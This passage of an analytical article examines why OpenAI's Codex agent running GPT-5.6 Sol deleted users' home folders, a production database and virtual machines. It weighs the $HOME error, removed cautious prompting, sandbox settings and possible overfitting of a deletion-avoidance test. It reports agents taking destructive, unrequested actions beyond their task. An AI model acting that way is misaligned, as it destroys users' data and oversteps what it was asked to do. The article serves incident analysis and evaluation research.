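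`$HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs look up, and it normally holds the location of the user's personal folder. Pointing it at an empty temporary folder is a sensible way to keep a test from touching the user's settings. But if the new value applied to only one command, and the agent later tries to remove the temporary folder by deleting `$HOME`, it will delete the user's personal folder instead. This is one way the error could arise, and it fits the command in Shumer's case.

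The `$HOME` error doesn't explain Lemos's case nearly as well. Deleting a home folder wouldn't normally delete a production database, and his account describes an agent that decided to clean up data after a test. it-daily presents the error as the cause of both incidents, but Sottiaux wrote only that it was the most common pattern. Lemos's case looks more like the one with the virtual machines, where the agent took a destructive step that the user hadn't asked for. Calling every case an "honest mistake" would hide that difference.

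Codex's default sandbox would probably have prevented both losses. It restricts file changes to the project folder, so an attempt to delete the home folder would have failed, and it turns off network access, so the agent could not have reached a database on another server. Vaughan writes that all the reported deletions happened in full-access mode without the sandbox. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* reports that Sottiaux also said the system should not behave this way even when a user has turned the safeguards off. That seems right, because a user who gives an agent full access hasn't asked it to delete the home folder.

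### The fixes

According to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*, OpenAI announced in July a new developer message (its standing instructions to the model), more guidance towards safer permission settings, and additional safeguards in the harness. It also promised a full post-mortem.

The reports of OpenAI's mitigations in August are secondhand. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`, stronger automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and further reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing The Decoder, adds that Codex now verifies a target before deleting it.

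Only the additional reinforcement learning changes the model itself, and it probably took effect after the other measures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update from 6 August, states that Codex was still using the July versions of Sol and Luna. Any drop in deletions before that date must have come from the harness, the instructions or users' caution. On 3 August, OpenAI added new prompt-injection results to the web version of the July card but did not revise the wording on destructive actions.

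The further training could have the same weakness as the earlier training. If OpenAI rewards the model for handling `$HOME` correctly and then tests it on `$HOME`, a high score will again show only that the model learned what it was trained on. A more useful test would include cleanup tasks that weren't in the training, such as ones involving a database address that points to the live system, a virtual machine with a similar name, or a Windows junction that leads out of the folder.

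### Which explanations fit

On the day it released Sol, OpenAI reported that the model had a lower avoidance score than GPT-5.5 and more severe misbehaviour in simulation. The deletions came afterwards. This is therefore not a case of a rising score hiding a growing problem, and the lower score counts against citing it as proof that OpenAI trained to the test.

It is still reasonable to suspect narrow training in the earlier models. The training closely resembles the test, GPT-5.3-Codex improved on the test while doing worse in long sessions, and GPT-5.5 improved while more often treating other people's work as its own. We would expect all of this if the models had learned mainly to respect edits that appear in the middle of a task. But the change in prompting could account for part of the February gain, and the long-session results later improved greatly. No published result separates the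 effect of the simulated user from the other changes between models.

Missing coverage better explains why a model that avoids overwriting in 83% of difficult runs could still delete a home folder. The test partly covers this kind of action but not the misjudgement that led to it. No other user was editing Shumer's files, and the agent apparently thought it was removing a temporary folder, so a habit of respecting unexpected edits would not have helped. The same is true of the virtual machines and, as far as the accounts show, of Lemos's database.

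OpenAI can fairly say that it described the test accurately, as a test of overwriting, but the heading in its cards, "Avoiding Accidental Data-Destructive Actions", is broader. The deletions weaken any reassurance a reader took from that heading, though they don't show that the score of 0.83 is inflated.

Harness settings explain why the errors did so much damage, but not why they appeared when they did, because full-access mode is older than GPT-5.6. In March, a user reported in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026) that files had vanished from the desktop and several project folders while Codex was running GPT-5.4 with full access. If that report is right, mass deletions outside the project folder were possible with a model that scored 0.86. The cautious prompting, however, was removed in July. OpenAI's first remedy included new instructions to the model, which suggests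 that the removal may have contributed. Without scores for Sol with the old prompting, we can't tell how much it mattered.

Growth in use must have contributed as well. Altman said that use of OpenAI's agents grew 2.5-fold in one week in July. If the simulated sixfold rise also held for outside users and nothing else changed, a complete switch from GPT-5.5 to Sol during such a week would, by the product formula, raise the expected number of public incidents about 16-fold. Most of that increase would come from the change of model. This calculation is rough because both rates come from OpenAI's staff, and because press attention to a new flagship model was surely higher than usual.

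The remaining explanation, the model's persistence, has the best direct support. OpenAI compared Sol with GPT-5.5 from the same starting points and found that Sol overreached more, and it saw a similar increase in real internal use. Persistence fits Lemos's account well. It fits the `$HOME` error less directly, since mistaking one folder for another is a slip rather than a disregard for limits. But an agent that takes more steps without asking has more chances to make such a slip, and the user has fewer chances to catch it.

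The most probable explanation is that the model was more persistent, the test did not sample these mistakes, and users had removed the protection that would have contained them. Outside testing doesn't help much, because no public red-team result measures how often Sol deletes the wrong thing in ordinary work.

### The data that would decide the rest

OpenAI could resolve most of the remaining uncertainty without publishing the tasks themselves. The most useful results would be:

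- Sol's avoidance score with the old cautious prompting and GPT-5.5's without it, along with the number of tasks. This would separate the change of model from the change of instructions.
- Sol's results in the long-session test, which would show whether it is worse at cleaning up around a user's work.
- Scores for two copies of a model that differ only in the simulated-user training, on the existing test and on new deletion tasks of matched difficulty. A gain on the first and none on the second would be good evidence of overfitting.
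- Confirmed deletions per million full-access runs, separately for GPT-5.5 and Sol over the same weeks. These would show whether the sixfold difference in simulation also appeared among customers.
- Results before and after the August training, on kinds of deletion that the training did not include.

In the GitHub post *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger reports that Codex running GPT-6 Sol, a later model, wrecked a server after being asked to reboot it, at a cost of more than $10,000. One user's report can't show whether such failures have become rarer, but a failure rate on deletion tasks that OpenAI had kept out of the training could.
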